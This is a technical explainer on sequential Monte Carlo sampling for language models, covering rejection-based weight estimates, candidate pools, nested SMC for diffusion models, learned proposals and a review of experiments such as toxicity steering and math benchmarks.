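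In SMC-RS, η plays the role that M plays in Algorithm 3, and a wrong value has similar effects. If η is too small, the algorithm cuts off the largest increases in V̂ and copies the best steps too rarely. If η is too large, the number of draws grows in proportion to it. However, η can differ between rounds, because it cancels in Bayes' rule within each round. If a twist's values all jump at one length, η needs to be large only at that length. The twist also doesn't have to be on the right scale. If the coin sampler uses the reward so far, 2^(ones so far), as its twist, V̂ doubles with a 1 and stays the same with a 0. With η = 2, the sampler again accepts every 1 and half of the 0s.

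In practice, a round of SMC-RS has no fixed length. If all N parents are close to a dead end, almost every trial fails and the loop may run very long. If none of them has a valid continuation, the loop never ends. SMC with the naive proposal would still finish the round in these cases, but with poor particles or with weights that are all zero. An implementation of SMC-RS therefore needs a limit on the number of trials. If it draws sentences in parallel, it should keep the first N acceptances in the order their trials started, because keeping whichever sentences finish first would favour short ones.

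### Counting the rejections

A sampler can also keep each parent and estimate the parent's weight from the number of rejections. Lipkin and colleagues do this for constraints on single tokens, such as a rule that a partial program must parse. Such a constraint is a twist that equals 0 or 1, so each particle's weight is Z(x), the probability that its next token is allowed, and rejection sampling takes 1/Z(x) draws on average.

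The obvious estimate of Z(x), one over the number of draws, is too high on average. When Z(x) is 0.1, for instance, the estimate averages 0.256, mainly because a success on the first draw gives an estimate of 1. Using more particles does not remove this error. In the two-token example, the estimates average 0.047 after a 0 and 0.995 after a 1, while the true values are 0.01 and 0.99. With those average weights, 30% of the outputs would be 01, compared with 8.3% under the target.

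Running the loop again fixes the problem. In weighted rejection sampling, the sampler keeps the token from the first loop and then runs k more loops only to count their draws. If all k + 1 loops together take t draws, the estimate is

Ẑ = k / (t − 1).

The estimate k/(t − 1) is unbiased. The last draw is always a success, and the other t − 1 draws contain k successes, with every order equally likely. Given t, the first draw is therefore a success with probability k/(t − 1). Averaging this over t gives the overall probability that the first draw succeeds, which is Z(x). One extra loop is enough for an unbiased estimate, and more loops reduce the noise.

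Simple rejection sampling can waste many draws on the same forbidden token. Suppose the rule again forbids words of more than five letters, and the model has just written "mortg". The forbidden token "age" has probability 0.95, 49,000 other forbidden tokens share 0.049 equally, and the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.001. Simple rejection sampling then takes 1,000 draws on average to get an allowed token, and about 950 of them are "age".

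Adaptive rejection sampling removes each rejected token from the vocabulary and rescales the remaining probabilities. A forbidden token of probability p then comes up before the first allowed token with probability p/(p + Z). Summing this over all forbidden tokens gives about 50 expected rejections in the example, instead of 999. The sampler cannot reject more tokens than there are forbidden ones, however small Z is. The accepted token still follows the optimal proposal, because removing forbidden tokens leaves the relative probabilities of the allowed ones unchanged.

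The number of rejections now says less about Z, since even a tiny Z may lead to only one or two. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS) therefore also uses the probabilities of the removed tokens. After the sampler has accepted a token, it runs a second loop over the tokens that it hasn't yet rejected. Let ψ be the total probability of the tokens it rejected in the first loop, and let n be the number of rejections in both loops together. The estimate is

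Ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1).

Lipkin and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased by treating the rejected tokens as extra random variables in an importance sampler. We can also prove it directly by listing the rejected tokens from both loops in order, followed by the token that ends the second loop. The first accepted token, a, could have come at any of n + 1 places among the n rejections. The probability of a given list with a at a given place is the probability that a single loop would produce that list, times π_ref(a | x)/(1 − ψ). Multiplying by Ẑ gives π_ref(a | x)/(n + 1) times the probability of the list. Summing over the n + 1 places and then over all lists gives π_ref(a | x). Runs that return a therefore contribute π_ref(a | x) to the expected value of Ẑ, and summing over all allowed tokens gives Z(x).

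In the two-token example after a 0, the true value of Z is 0.01. The AWRS estimate is 0.005 in 99% of cases, 0.5 in 0.99% and 1 in 0.01%. These estimates average to exactly 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but most are half the true value and a few are far too high. Weighted rejection sampling with one extra loop has a standard deviation of 0.02, but it takes 200 draws on average, whereas AWRS checks at most two distinct tokens. The naive proposal's weight is 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

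SMC can use such noisy weights because it averages them over many particles. The proof of its convergence relies on the expected weight for each possible next step, so the weight itself can be random. For every step a, the average weight that the sampler gives to a must equal π_ref(a | x) V̂(xa)/V̂(x), counting runs that return another step as zero. Lipkin and colleagues call such weights properly weighted. Both of their estimates satisfy this condition, so SMC still converges to the target as N grows, and the product of the average weights is still an unbiased estimate of C. An estimate of Z could be unbiased on its own and still fail the condition if it tended to be too high whenever the sampler returned certain tokens.

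When N is small, noise pulls the resampling probabilities of good and bad particles closer together and makes SMC delete some particles needlessly, which reduces variety. But the argument also applies to Algorithm 6, whose plain averages are unbiased and independent of the step drawn, so it would converge even with one draw per estimate instead of hundreds of thousands. In the coin example, one draw gives weights with a variance of 1/9, as large as under the naive proposal. Under the naive proposal, however, the heavy particles are always the ones that drew a 1, while here the noise is unrelated to the particle's token, so each output token is still a 1 with probability exactly 2/3. The high precision in the theory protects against the worst case, and a user may need much less.

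AWRS works only when each step is a single token and the rule either allows or forbids it. It needs the probability of each rejected token, and one rejection has to rule a token out for good. With a graded twist, the sampler may reject a step on one trial and accept it on the next. Weighted rejection sampling has neither restriction. If a sampler accepts each sentence with probability V̂(xa)/(η V̂(x)), the acceptance rate is Z(x)/(η V̂(x)), so η times the estimated rate is an unbiased estimate of the weight. In the coin example, two loops take fewer than three draws per particle and provide both the step and its weight.

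## Candidate pools and learned proposals

Unlike rejection sampling, a candidate pool fixes the number of draws in advance and needs no bound on V̂. From a partial text x, the sampler draws M next steps from the base model, computes V̂ for each, and picks one with probability proportional to its V̂. The particle's incremental weight is

w = Z̄ / V̂(x),

where Z̄ is the average of V̂ over the pool. Each particle needs M draws and M scores per step. With M = 1 the weight becomes V̂(xa)/V̂(x), and the method is the same as the naive proposal.

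### An approximate step with an exact weight

In the coin example with V̂ = V* and M = 2, choosing between two candidates is the same calculation as a round of SMC with two naive particles, so the chosen token is a 1 with probability 7/12 instead of the optimal proposal's 2/3. Larger pools bring this probability closer to 2/3, as larger populations did.

The weights correct for this difference. They are 4/3 for a pool of two 1s, 1 for a mixed pool and 2/3 for a pool of two 0s. A pool of two 1s has probability 1/4. A mixed pool has probability 1/2, and the sampler picks the 1 from it two thirds of the time. The average weight on a 1 is therefore 1/4 × 4/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, which is the correct share. So SMC with pools converges to the target as N grows, even if M is only 2.

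The same is true for any twist. The sampler can't easily compute its probability of choosing a particular step, because that would mean summing over every pool that might contain it. But it can compute the probability of the whole record of the draw, which consists of the M candidates and the position k of the chosen one:

π_ref(a₁ | x) × … × π_ref(a_M | x) × V̂(xa_k) / (M Z̄).

An ideal procedure would pick a position k at random, fill it from the optimal proposal, and fill the other positions from the base model. Its probability for the same record has Z(x) in place of Z̄, so the ratio of the ideal probability to the actual one is Z̄/Z(x). Multiplying this ratio by the optimal proposal's weight, Z(x)/V̂(x), cancels the unknown Z(x) and leaves Z̄/V̂(x). This is therefore an exact importance weight on the enlarged space of records, even though the chosen step follows the optimal proposal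 only approximately.

This works only if the weight comes from the same pool as the step. If the sampler averaged V̂ over a second pool, the weight would be unrelated to the chosen coin token, and 58% of the output tokens would be 1s however many particles it used. After rejection sampling, the step is already exact, so the weight can use separate draws.

A pool can also miss a rare step. The sampler then moves on without it, whereas rejection sampling would keep drawing. In the earlier proof example, a pool of 32 sentences lacks the needed lemma 72% of the time. But a pool that contains the lemma once has about 17 times the weight of one without it, so resampling replaces most of the particles that missed it.

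In the coin example, N particles with pools of M give exactly the same output distribution as NM particles with the naive proposal. Picking a particle by its pool's average weight, and then a candidate within that pool, is the same as picking among all NM candidates. The match is exact because a coin particle's past does not affect its next weight. In general, NM separate particles can preserve a wider variety of openings, so pools are most attractive when generating M candidates from one text takes less compute than running M particles.

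### Nested SMC for diffusion language models

Drawing extra candidates takes little compute in discrete diffusion language models. Such a model starts from a fully masked text and fills in the masks over T steps, so a particle is a whole text with gaps instead of a prefix. One step can fill many positions at once, and a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions, so the sampler can't list all the next steps. But one pass of the model gives token probabilities for every position, and the sampler can then draw any number of candidates without running the model again.

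*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) applies candidate pools to discrete diffusion models. The method is called nested SMC because each particle runs its own small sampler inside the main one. The fully adapted version resamples parents according to their pool averages before picking steps. As in the fully adapted filter described earlier, copies of the same parent can then take different steps. But the copies share a pool of M candidates, so any two pick the same one with probability at least 1/M.

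To estimate the twist, the model generates K completions of each candidate, filling all remaining masks in a single step, and the sampler averages their exponentiated rewards. With N = 4, M = 8 and K = 4, each diffusion step needs 128 reward evaluations, compared with 16 for the naive proposal. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues instead compare methods by the number of model passes, since reward evaluations usually take less compute, and they count N passes per step for every SMC method. That count seems too low for nested SMC, because the model also needs a pass over each candidate if the completions are to reflect the tokens just filled in.

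Because the value estimates are random, the sampler should store the estimate it computed for the chosen candidate and divide by that same number in the next step. A new estimate would not cancel the old one, and the resulting error would remain even with infinitely many particles.

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also correct an algorithm that Uehara and colleagues published as "nested SMC" in a 2025 tutorial. Like the softmax sampler above, the original algorithm never divides the new V̂ by the old one. In the coin example with T = 3, its probability of a 1 would approach 8/9 for the first token and 4/5 for the second as N grows. Only the last token would have the correct probability of 2/3.

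### Correcting one text at a time

A sampler can also use pools without a population of particles. In Algorithm 2 of Zhu and Lu, it writes one complete text at a time, with a pool at every step, and decides whether the new text should replace the one it currently holds. Let R be the product of Z̄/V̂(x) over all T steps, which is the total weight that the text would carry in SMC without resampling. The sampler accepts the first text automatically, and each later one with probability

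min(1, R_new / R_current).

This is a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Such algorithms repeatedly propose a replacement and accept it at a rate that leaves the target distribution unchanged.

For a text of a single coin token and M = 2, the first text is a 1 with probability 0.583. For the current text, this probability rises to 0.653 after one more pass and 0.664 after two. The acceptance ratio is exact for the same reason as the SMC weights, so the distribution of the current text converges to the target as the number of passes grows, whatever the pool size. The user does not need to know the ratio bound L.

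Small pools slow the algorithm down, because a text that happens to get a very large R can block replacements for many passes. Suppose every pool average is within a fraction ξ of Z(x), and let b be [(1+ε)(1+ξ)/(1−ξ)]^(T−1), where ε is the Bellman error. Zhu and Lu prove that each pass removes at least a fraction 1/b² of the remaining error. At T = 20 with ε and ξ both 0.01, this minimum is about 32%. b stays bounded as texts get longer only if ε and ξ both shrink like 1/T, and averages that precise require pools of order T² candidates.

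Zhu and Lu also analyse a variant that draws the steps by rejection sampling (Appendix G). Its steps are exact, but R now contains the true normalisers, which the sampler must estimate. Their analysis treats the estimation errors as errors in the acceptance probability, which accumulate over the passes. This may overstate the error. If the estimates are unbiased and the sampler stores them with the current text instead of recomputing them, they become part of the record, as a pool does, and the algorithm still converges to the target.

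### Learned proposals

A pool sampler repeats the computation for its candidates with every new text. A learned proposal moves much of that computation into training. The user trains a model q to produce steps that are likely under the target, and the general weight formula corrects for the remaining errors in q. Each step needs a pass of q, a pass of the base model and one new twist value. The sampler converges to the target as N grows, provided that q gives nonzero probability to every step that is possible under the target.

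Zhao and colleagues discuss variational proposals, which are trained to match the reward-tilted target π* over whole texts. One that matched π* exactly would be the globally optimal proposal. One training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for tuning language models, which here minimises KL(q‖π*). As shown at the start, this is equivalent to maximising reward minus a KL penalty, so anyone who tunes a model that way is already training a proposal. Zhao and colleagues view sampling from a tuned model as a simple case of SMC with no resampling.

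An existing reward-tuned model can serve as the proposal q, but only if the user can compute its probabilities, which are needed to calculate the weights. The reward and β used in tuning don't have to match those of the target because the weights correct for the difference, although a poor match makes the weights more uneven.

Tuning can easily go too far. Suppose the tuned model in the coin example draws a 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 2/3. With V̂ = V*, the variance of the weights is 1/9, the same as with a fair coin, so the tuning has not reduced it. At 0.9 the variance is about 0.6. If the model draws only 1s, all weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum, but SMC can never output a 0.

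PPO's loss does little to prevent such a collapse. For the proposal that draws only 1s, KL(q‖π*) is 0.41 per token, while KL(π*‖q) is infinite. Distributional policy gradient (DPG), the other method that Zhao and colleagues consider, minimises KL(π*‖q), but it needs samples from the target. SMC can supply approximate samples, and for some tasks exact ones are easy to get. For example, to train a proposal for reviews with a given star rating, one can generate reviews from the base model and draw a rating for each from a rating model. Each review is then an exact sample from the target for the rating it received.

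Ou, Pani and Li (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting*, train the proposal on the weights themselves. Their log-variance objective minimises the variance of the logarithm of a text's total weight. Up to a constant, this is

Var[ log( π_ref(y) φ(y) / q(y) ) ].

The training texts can come from any distribution that covers the same outcomes, so this method needs neither target samples nor C. Rewards must be positive because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

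The objective still depends on where the training texts come from. In the coin example, as q approaches a coin that always lands on 1, the objective grows without limit if the texts come from the base model, but shrinks to zero if they come from q itself, because q almost never produces a text containing a 0.

The objective leads to the globally optimal proposal, although Ou and colleagues present it as a way to learn the one-step optimal proposal. This is because the V̂ ratios telescope over a whole text, so the intermediate twists cancel, and the variance is zero only if q is the reward-tilted target itself.

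Because the variance over whole texts is hard to estimate, they train on single steps. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithm of a step's weight and a learned number F(t), which depends only on the step number t. If the twist is exact, the one-step optimal proposal minimises this loss whatever the source of the training texts. Their Proposition 3 states this as a general result, but it can fail when the twist is imperfect. The logarithm of the weight under the optimal proposal, log(Z(x)/V̂(x)), then differs between parents. A single F(t) can't match all of them, so training can lower the loss by moving q away from the optimal proposal. Letting F depend on the text x would solve this, because only the optimal proposal could then bring the loss to zero.

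A user can also get a better proposal without any training. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) suggests giving a language model an additional prompt that describes the task and using its output as the proposal. SMC then only has to correct the prompted model's mistakes. Nearly any heuristic can serve as a proposal, as long as the weights account for it.

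### Proposals in closed form

For some twists, a simple formula gives the proposal's probability for every token. Token-level constraint masks are a common example. A mask sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. As mentioned earlier, Loula and colleagues use only the fast checks in the proposal and leave slower ones, such as running a partial program, to the weights. The twist is then a product of a fast part and a slow part, V̂ = V̂_fast × V̂_slow, and the weight is

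w = Z_fast(x) × V̂_slow(xa) / V̂_slow(x).

Z_fast(x) is the total probability of the allowed tokens, which the sampler already computes to rescale their probabilities. The slow check runs only once per particle per step. If a program can run only after a complete line, V̂_slow can stay unchanged until the line ends.

This sampler also converges to the target as N grows, provided that a partial text scores zero only when none of its completions is acceptable. A check that gives zero to every unfinished program that fails a test would delete programs that might have passed once completed, and reweighting could not recover them.

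Ou and colleagues use the gradient of the reward to approximate the optimal proposal for graded rewards. They treat the reward as a smooth function of the tokens and approximate it linearly around the current text, so one reward evaluation and one gradient give an estimated score for every possible next token. The approximation is exact for the coins, because the logarithm of their reward is proportional to the number of 1s. It may be poor for other rewards, but the weights can correct for this because the formula gives q exactly. The method needs a differentiable reward, so it cannot use rewards such as a program test.

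The last closed form is for targets without an external reward. The power distribution raises the base model's probability of each whole text to a power α > 1 and rescales, which makes likely texts more likely. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that this is a reward-tilted target with reward log π_ref(y) and β = 1/(α − 1). A simple proposal raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales, which is the same as lowering the sampling temperature. This proposal is one-step optimal if the twist is computed from the reward so far, as π_ref(x)^(α−1). The weight is then the sum of π_ref(a | x)^α over all tokens a, so the sampler needs no more model passes than ordinary generation.

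However, this proposal does not account for later tokens. Suppose that α = 2 and a text has two binary tokens. Under the base model, the first token is 1 with probability 0.6. After a 1, the second token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it is always 0. The texts 10, 11 and 00 therefore have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and their squares are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16. Under the power distribution, the first token is 1 with probability 0.18/0.34, or about 0.53. Under the proposal, this probability is about 0.69, because the first token is weighted by 0.6² or 0.4² without regard to the split that follows a 1.

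Tomihari and Sato show that the size of this error depends on how spread out the possible continuations are. They measure the spread by Rényi entropy, which for a power α is

H = log( Σ p^α ) / (1 − α),

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all continuations. To get the power distribution's odds between two tokens a and b, one has to multiply the cheap proposal's odds by exp((1 − α)(H_a − H_b)). In the example H is log 2 after a 1 and zero after a 0, so the factor is 1/2. They conclude that cheap one-step methods cannot reproduce the power distribution without information about whole continuations.

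That is right for a single particle, but with more particles the weights add the missing information one step later. In the example, a particle that starts with a 1 gets a weight of 0.5 in the second round, and one that starts with a 0 gets a weight of 1. With enough particles, 53% of outputs start with a 1, as they should. In a long text, though, the uncertainty that a token causes may appear only many steps later, after resampling has removed the better alternatives.

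Tomihari and Sato instead do the extra computation during training. They draw samples from the power distribution with a slow sampler and fine-tune the base model on them, a method they call power self-distillation. The distilled model then generates text with no more compute than ordinary sampling. They use it on its own, so any errors from training remain in its output. It could also serve as a learned proposal, with SMC weights to correct those errors.

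## What experiments show about the choice of proposal

Zhu and Lu's paper is theoretical, so evidence on how much a better proposal helps in practice has to come from other work. Four studies have each run SMC on the same task with the naive proposal and with one closer to optimal. In all four, the better proposal generally did at least as well with the same number of particles or fewer. That alone is weak evidence, because a better proposal usually requires more computation per particle. It matters more whether the advantage remains when both samplers get the same amount of computation, and the studies count computation in different ways.

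### A learned twist that scores every token

In the comparison closest to the theory, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Their target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. The base model writes such stories so rarely that finding one by rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The researchers trained a twist for this target and used it with both proposals.

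The experiments measured how closely each sampler matched the target using two estimates of log C, where C is the target's normalising constant. The product of the average weights in an SMC run is an unbiased estimate of C, so the average of its logarithm is at most log C. If one particle is instead forced to follow an exact sample from the target, the average logarithm is at least log C. The gap between the two averages is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the output distribution and the target, so a small gap guarantees nearly exact sampling.

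Without resampling, the naive proposal usually failed to produce a single qualifying story. With resampling and enough particles, it closed the gap, but the optimal proposal did so with "orders of magnitude" fewer particles. Resampling made no visible difference to the optimal proposal's results, as expected with an accurate twist.

Fewer particles meant less computation here because this twist scores all next tokens in one pass, so each particle takes about the same computation under either proposal. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the twist, though, and how well it is trained matters a great deal.

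Zhao and colleagues tested proposals on an infilling task, in which the model writes 15 tokens that have to lead into a given continuation of ten. They trained the twist in four ways and measured the KL divergence from the target to the optimal proposal for each twist, using a single particle. The average divergence was 7.4 for the best training method and 19.9 for the worst. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of exp(KL) samples, these divergences require roughly 1,700 and 400 million texts. A proposal trained directly with DPG had a divergence of 4.9, or about 130 texts, which was lower than the optimal proposal's divergence with any of the four learned twists. On two easier tasks, toxic stories and one-star reviews, the optimal proposal with the best twist had a slightly lower divergence than the DPG proposal.

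### Rules that a program checks

Lipkin and colleagues also changed the proposal while keeping the twist fixed. Their twist is 1 if the partial text still obeys a rule, as checked by a program, and 0 otherwise. They compared the naive proposal with ten particles to adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS) with five. All five tasks used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the times are in seconds per example.

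| Task | Naive: score | Naive: time | AWRS: score | AWRS: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (SQL) | 0.596 | 2.89 | 0.608 | 5.33 |
| JSON documents | 0.866 | 6.31 | 0.903 | 10.51 |
| Inferring a planner's goal | 0.479 | 3.20 | 0.528 | 2.62 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.549 | 2.04 | 0.568 | 1.52 |
| Matching a text pattern | 0.796 | 0.20 | 0.990 | 0.36 |

AWRS scored higher on every task, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all except pattern matching. It also took 70 to 80% longer on three of the five tasks, despite using half as many particles.

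Samplers with these particle counts do not take the same running time. Lipkin and colleagues also varied the number of particles and report that AWRS reached higher accuracy in less time on all five tasks. For molecules and patterns, a single AWRS particle beat the naive sampler with tens of particles. This is the best evidence at equal running time, although the programs were written in unoptimised Python and faster code could change the ratios.

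The large gain on pattern matching comes from patterns for which the base model hardly ever produces a valid text. The base model alone follows the pattern 57% of the time. If all patterns were equally hard, ten independent texts would all fail only about once in 4,600 attempts. But when Lipkin and colleagues generated ten texts and checked them at the end, they found no valid text about 22% of the time, so the failures must be concentrated in the hard patterns. As with the proof that needs an unlikely lemma, naive particles tend to miss the valid texts for these patterns, while rejection sampling eventually finds them.

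On this task and on JSON, the score measures whether the text follows the rule, so a sampler that enforces the rule is bound to do well. On SQL, where the rule covers only syntax but the score depends on whether the query returns the right data, the gain was about one percentage point.

In goal inference, having several weighted particles mattered more than having a better proposal. One particle that drew only allowed tokens scored 0.18, compared with 0.479 for ten naive particles and 0.528 for five AWRS particles. For molecules and patterns, one such particle did as well as five with AWRS. The rules for those two tasks allow a partial text only if some valid text begins with it, so a single particle cannot reach a dead end. It may still produce some valid texts too often, but the scores do not measure that.

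AWRS usually checked only two or three tokens per step, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000. It checked more when the rule excluded the tokens holding most of the model's probability. In the pattern task, rejection sampling without weights took 0.13 seconds per text, while checking the whole vocabulary took 6.9 seconds, with about the same accuracy. Better models need fewer checks because they break the rules less often. Even so, in one test, AWRS with a 1-billion-parameter model was faster and more accurate than the naive sampler with 8- and 70-billion-parameter models.

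An earlier study by Loula and colleagues gives less direct evidence. They put grammar rules into the proposal and slower checks into the weights, and ran SMC with ten particles on four tasks. The table compares sampling one text from the base model, sampling one text with the grammar enforced token by token, and running the full SMC method.

| Task | Base model | Grammar only | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
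| Goal inference | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| SQL | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |
| Data science in Python | 0.213 | not used | 0.407 |

Enforcing the grammar helped a little, and the rest of the method helped much more. The data-science task uses no grammar, so its proposal is the base model. Sequential Monte Carlo with this naive proposal, and a twist that runs the unfinished program and looks for errors, nearly doubled the accuracy of Llama 3 70B. On the other three tasks, Loula and colleagues did not run their full method without the grammar in the proposal, so we can't tell from the results how much the proposal contributed to the final scores.

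### Diffusion language models

Ou and colleagues reported the largest differences between proposals, in an experiment that steered a small diffusion language model toward toxic text. They generated 300 texts of 100 tokens for each method, and used one toxicity classifier as the reward and a second as a check.

| Proposal | Particles | Toxic by the reward classifier | Toxic by the second classifier |
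|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Gradient approximation | 1 | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Learned | 1 | 63.7% | 75.7% |
| Base model | 8 | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Gradient approximation | 8 | 95.0% | 86.3% |
| Learned | 8 | 100.0% | 99.7% |

One particle with either of the better proposals produced more toxic text than eight particles with the naive proposal. The second classifier's results agreed with the first's, which suggests that the samplers were not just exploiting quirks of the first classifier. But the comparison controls only for the number of particles, not for computation. The gradient approximation has to differentiate the reward model at every step, and the learned proposal has to be trained before use.

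A higher rate of toxic text also does not prove that a sampler is closer to the target. With enough particles, all three SMC samplers would converge to the target's own rate. The learned proposal may have overshot that rate, since its texts were less varied, with 44% distinct words compared with 57% for the naive proposal. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text lower probability, was 148 with the learned proposal and 132 with the naive one.

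In two small synthetic problems where Ou and colleagues could measure the distance to the target, SMC with the learned proposal came closest, though again with less variety. In a DNA-design task, SMC with the learned proposal improved the predicted activity of the sequences and a measure of how accessible they would be in a cell, but it did slightly worse than the naive proposal on three measures of how natural the sequences looked.

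In August 2026, Yadala Chanchu and colleagues compared the naive proposal with nested SMC on the same diffusion model. In their main test, with four particles and pools of eight candidates, the share of toxic texts rose from 25% under the naive proposal to 39% with nested SMC and 40% with the fully adapted version. In a separate test that rewarded fluency, perplexity fell from 49 to about 42 with both versions of nested SMC.

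Each percentage comes from 150 texts, so its standard error is about four percentage points. The paper also reports two different results for the same configuration of nested SMC, 59% and 70%. For both reasons, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

The main test gives the samplers equal numbers of model passes, but nested SMC makes eight times as many reward evaluations as the naive sampler. The naive sampler can also use extra evaluations, by averaging the reward over more completions of each particle, which makes its twist more accurate. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues tested this too, which gives a fairer comparison. In the table below, the naive sampler averages 16 completions per particle and the two nested samplers average four completions for each of four candidates, so all three make the same number of reward evaluations.

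| Particles | Reward evaluations per step | Naive | Nested | Fully adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 31% | 29% | 36% |
| 8 | 128 | 67% | 70% | 62% |

The advantage in toxicity disappears. The better twist helped about as much as the better proposal did. The nested samplers produced somewhat more fluent text, with a perplexity of 33 to 39 compared with 41 to 44, even though the reward was toxicity alone. They may also have needed more passes through the model than the paper counts, for the reason given in the previous section.

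Adding particles helped most. With four completions per particle, going from four to eight particles raised the naive sampler's result from 25% to 57%. Larger pools helped up to about eight candidates, after which the results levelled off.

In one difficult case, where the reward covered 300 tokens, the fully adapted version reached 47%, while nested SMC reached 30% and the naive proposal 29%. All three used eight particles. The two nested methods again made eight times as many reward evaluations as the naive one, but they made the same number as each other, so this cannot explain why the fully adapted version beat ordinary nested SMC. A plausible reason is that early estimates of the reward are very noisy for long texts, so it helps when copies of the same parent can take different steps.

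### Testing what makes the naive proposal inaccurate

Golowich and colleagues did not compare proposals in their main experiments. They found that action-level coverage and twist error both predict the sampling error of the naive proposal when the base model and the target are the same model under different prompts. The implications for other proposals depend on the details of the set-up.

The terminal reward in this task is the text's probability under the target's prompt divided by its probability under the base model's prompt. V* is the same ratio for a partial text, so the experimenters can compute the quantities that are normally unknown.

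The coverage test used the exact twist and sequences of 32 tokens. The target prompts asked for the same story in different styles, for instance as a news article. Some styles are much further from the base model's usual output than others, so coverage varies. The twist test used sequences of 64 tokens, and the base model was already the target. The twist favoured one of the wrong styles at the start, and this bias faded to zero by the last token.

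To measure the error, they ran SMC 200 times for each target and compared the outputs' average log-probabilities under the prompts involved with those of true samples from the target. This is a weaker test than total variation distance, because two distributions can have the same average log-probabilities and still differ.

The coverage result suggests that a better proposal would help when the twist is good. In the twist test, the optimal proposal could do harm, as in the earlier example of a misleading twist, because a single particle using it would start generating text in the wrong style. Testing both proposals on this task could show how accurate a twist has to be before following it improves the results.

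### Sampling accurately and answering correctly

Golowich and colleagues also applied the naive proposal to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and to harder problems from the AIME competition. A language model with about 1 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored them. They ran SMC and best-of-N with 32 particles, 100 times on each problem. Each method returned its highest-scoring finished solution.

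SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, and the pattern on AIME was similar. Earlier studies had reported only averages, which could have hidden many problems on which SMC did worse. Both methods had the same number of texts in this comparison, but SMC uses the process reward model at every step, whereas best-of-N needs it only once per solution.

Golowich and colleagues tested whether a more accurate twist improves the results, as the theory suggests it should. They took ten MATH500 problems and made the process reward model's scores more or less extreme. For each setting, they estimated the twist error, using the chi-square divergence from their theorem, and measured how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct. Contrary to their expectation, a larger divergence often went with higher accuracy.

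Their explanation is that extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but may also remove some kinds of correct solution. The target includes every correct solution, so losing some makes the divergence large, although this doesn't matter to someone who needs only one correct answer.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the first step of a solution decides whether it will be correct. The base model chooses a standard method 10% of the time and an unusual method 10% of the time, and both always succeed. The other 80% of the time, it chooses a method that always fails. The process reward model scores these first steps 0.9, 0.25 and 0.2, respectively. Under the intermediate target built from these scores, 42% of the partial solutions are on the way to a correct answer, and the chi-square divergence is 2.5. Raising the odds of each score to the fourth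 power makes the scores more extreme. The share on the way to a correct answer then rises to 97%, but the divergence rises to about 21, because the standard method now accounts for 96% of the partial solutions and the unusual one for about 1%, while the true target gives each of them half.

This does not contradict the theorem, which only bounds the distance from the target. The theorem also assumes that the twist equals the true reward on finished texts. In the mathematics experiments the sampler has no answer key, so the process reward model must also score finished solutions. With an answer key, the sampler could discard wrong solutions at the end, and making the scores more extreme would help less.

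Loula and colleagues appear to have found the reverse, since their more accurate methods were also closer to the target. But they measured distance with KL(q‖π*), where q is the distribution of the sampler's outputs. That divergence is infinite if the sampler ever produces a text that the target rules out, but it can be modest if the sampler keeps repeating one acceptable text. It is therefore much closer to a measure of accuracy than the chi-square divergence that Golowich and colleagues used, which mainly penalises a sampler for missing parts of the target. Loula and colleagues also kept the target and the checks fixed while changing the algorithm, and they estimated the divergence on only one problem per task.

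How good a proposal is depends on the task. The learned proposal of Ou and colleagues had a 100% success rate but produced less varied texts. It may be ideal for finding one text that meets a requirement, but it is less suitable for estimating how often a model shows some behaviour or for producing a representative set of texts.

The strongest results on practical tasks provide little evidence about the choice of proposal. In April 2026, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B with their SMC method scored 87.8% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 78.4% on MATH500. Across three 7-billion-parameter models, the method beat the best competing sampling methods on HumanEval by 9.1 to 15.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it also outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights.

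The proposal is the base model at a lower temperature. In the main stage of the method, the target is built from the same low-temperature model, so the proposal is naive for that target and the weights depend only on the reward. The method then rewrites the last part of some low-reward duplicates and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how well the old and new versions are each likely to continue. The improvement over the base model therefore combines the effects of the lower temperature, the resampling and the rewriting, which the headline results do not separate.

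None of these studies compares the naive and optimal proposals on mathematics problems with whole sentences as steps, the setting that Zhu and Lu analyse. Such a test would need to equalise the number of scores as well as the number of particles, because rejection sampling also scores the sentences it discards, and the naive sampler could use that computation for more particles. In the set-up of Golowich and colleagues, the process reward model is about seven times the size of the model that generates the solutions, so scoring a sentence can take more computation than generating it.
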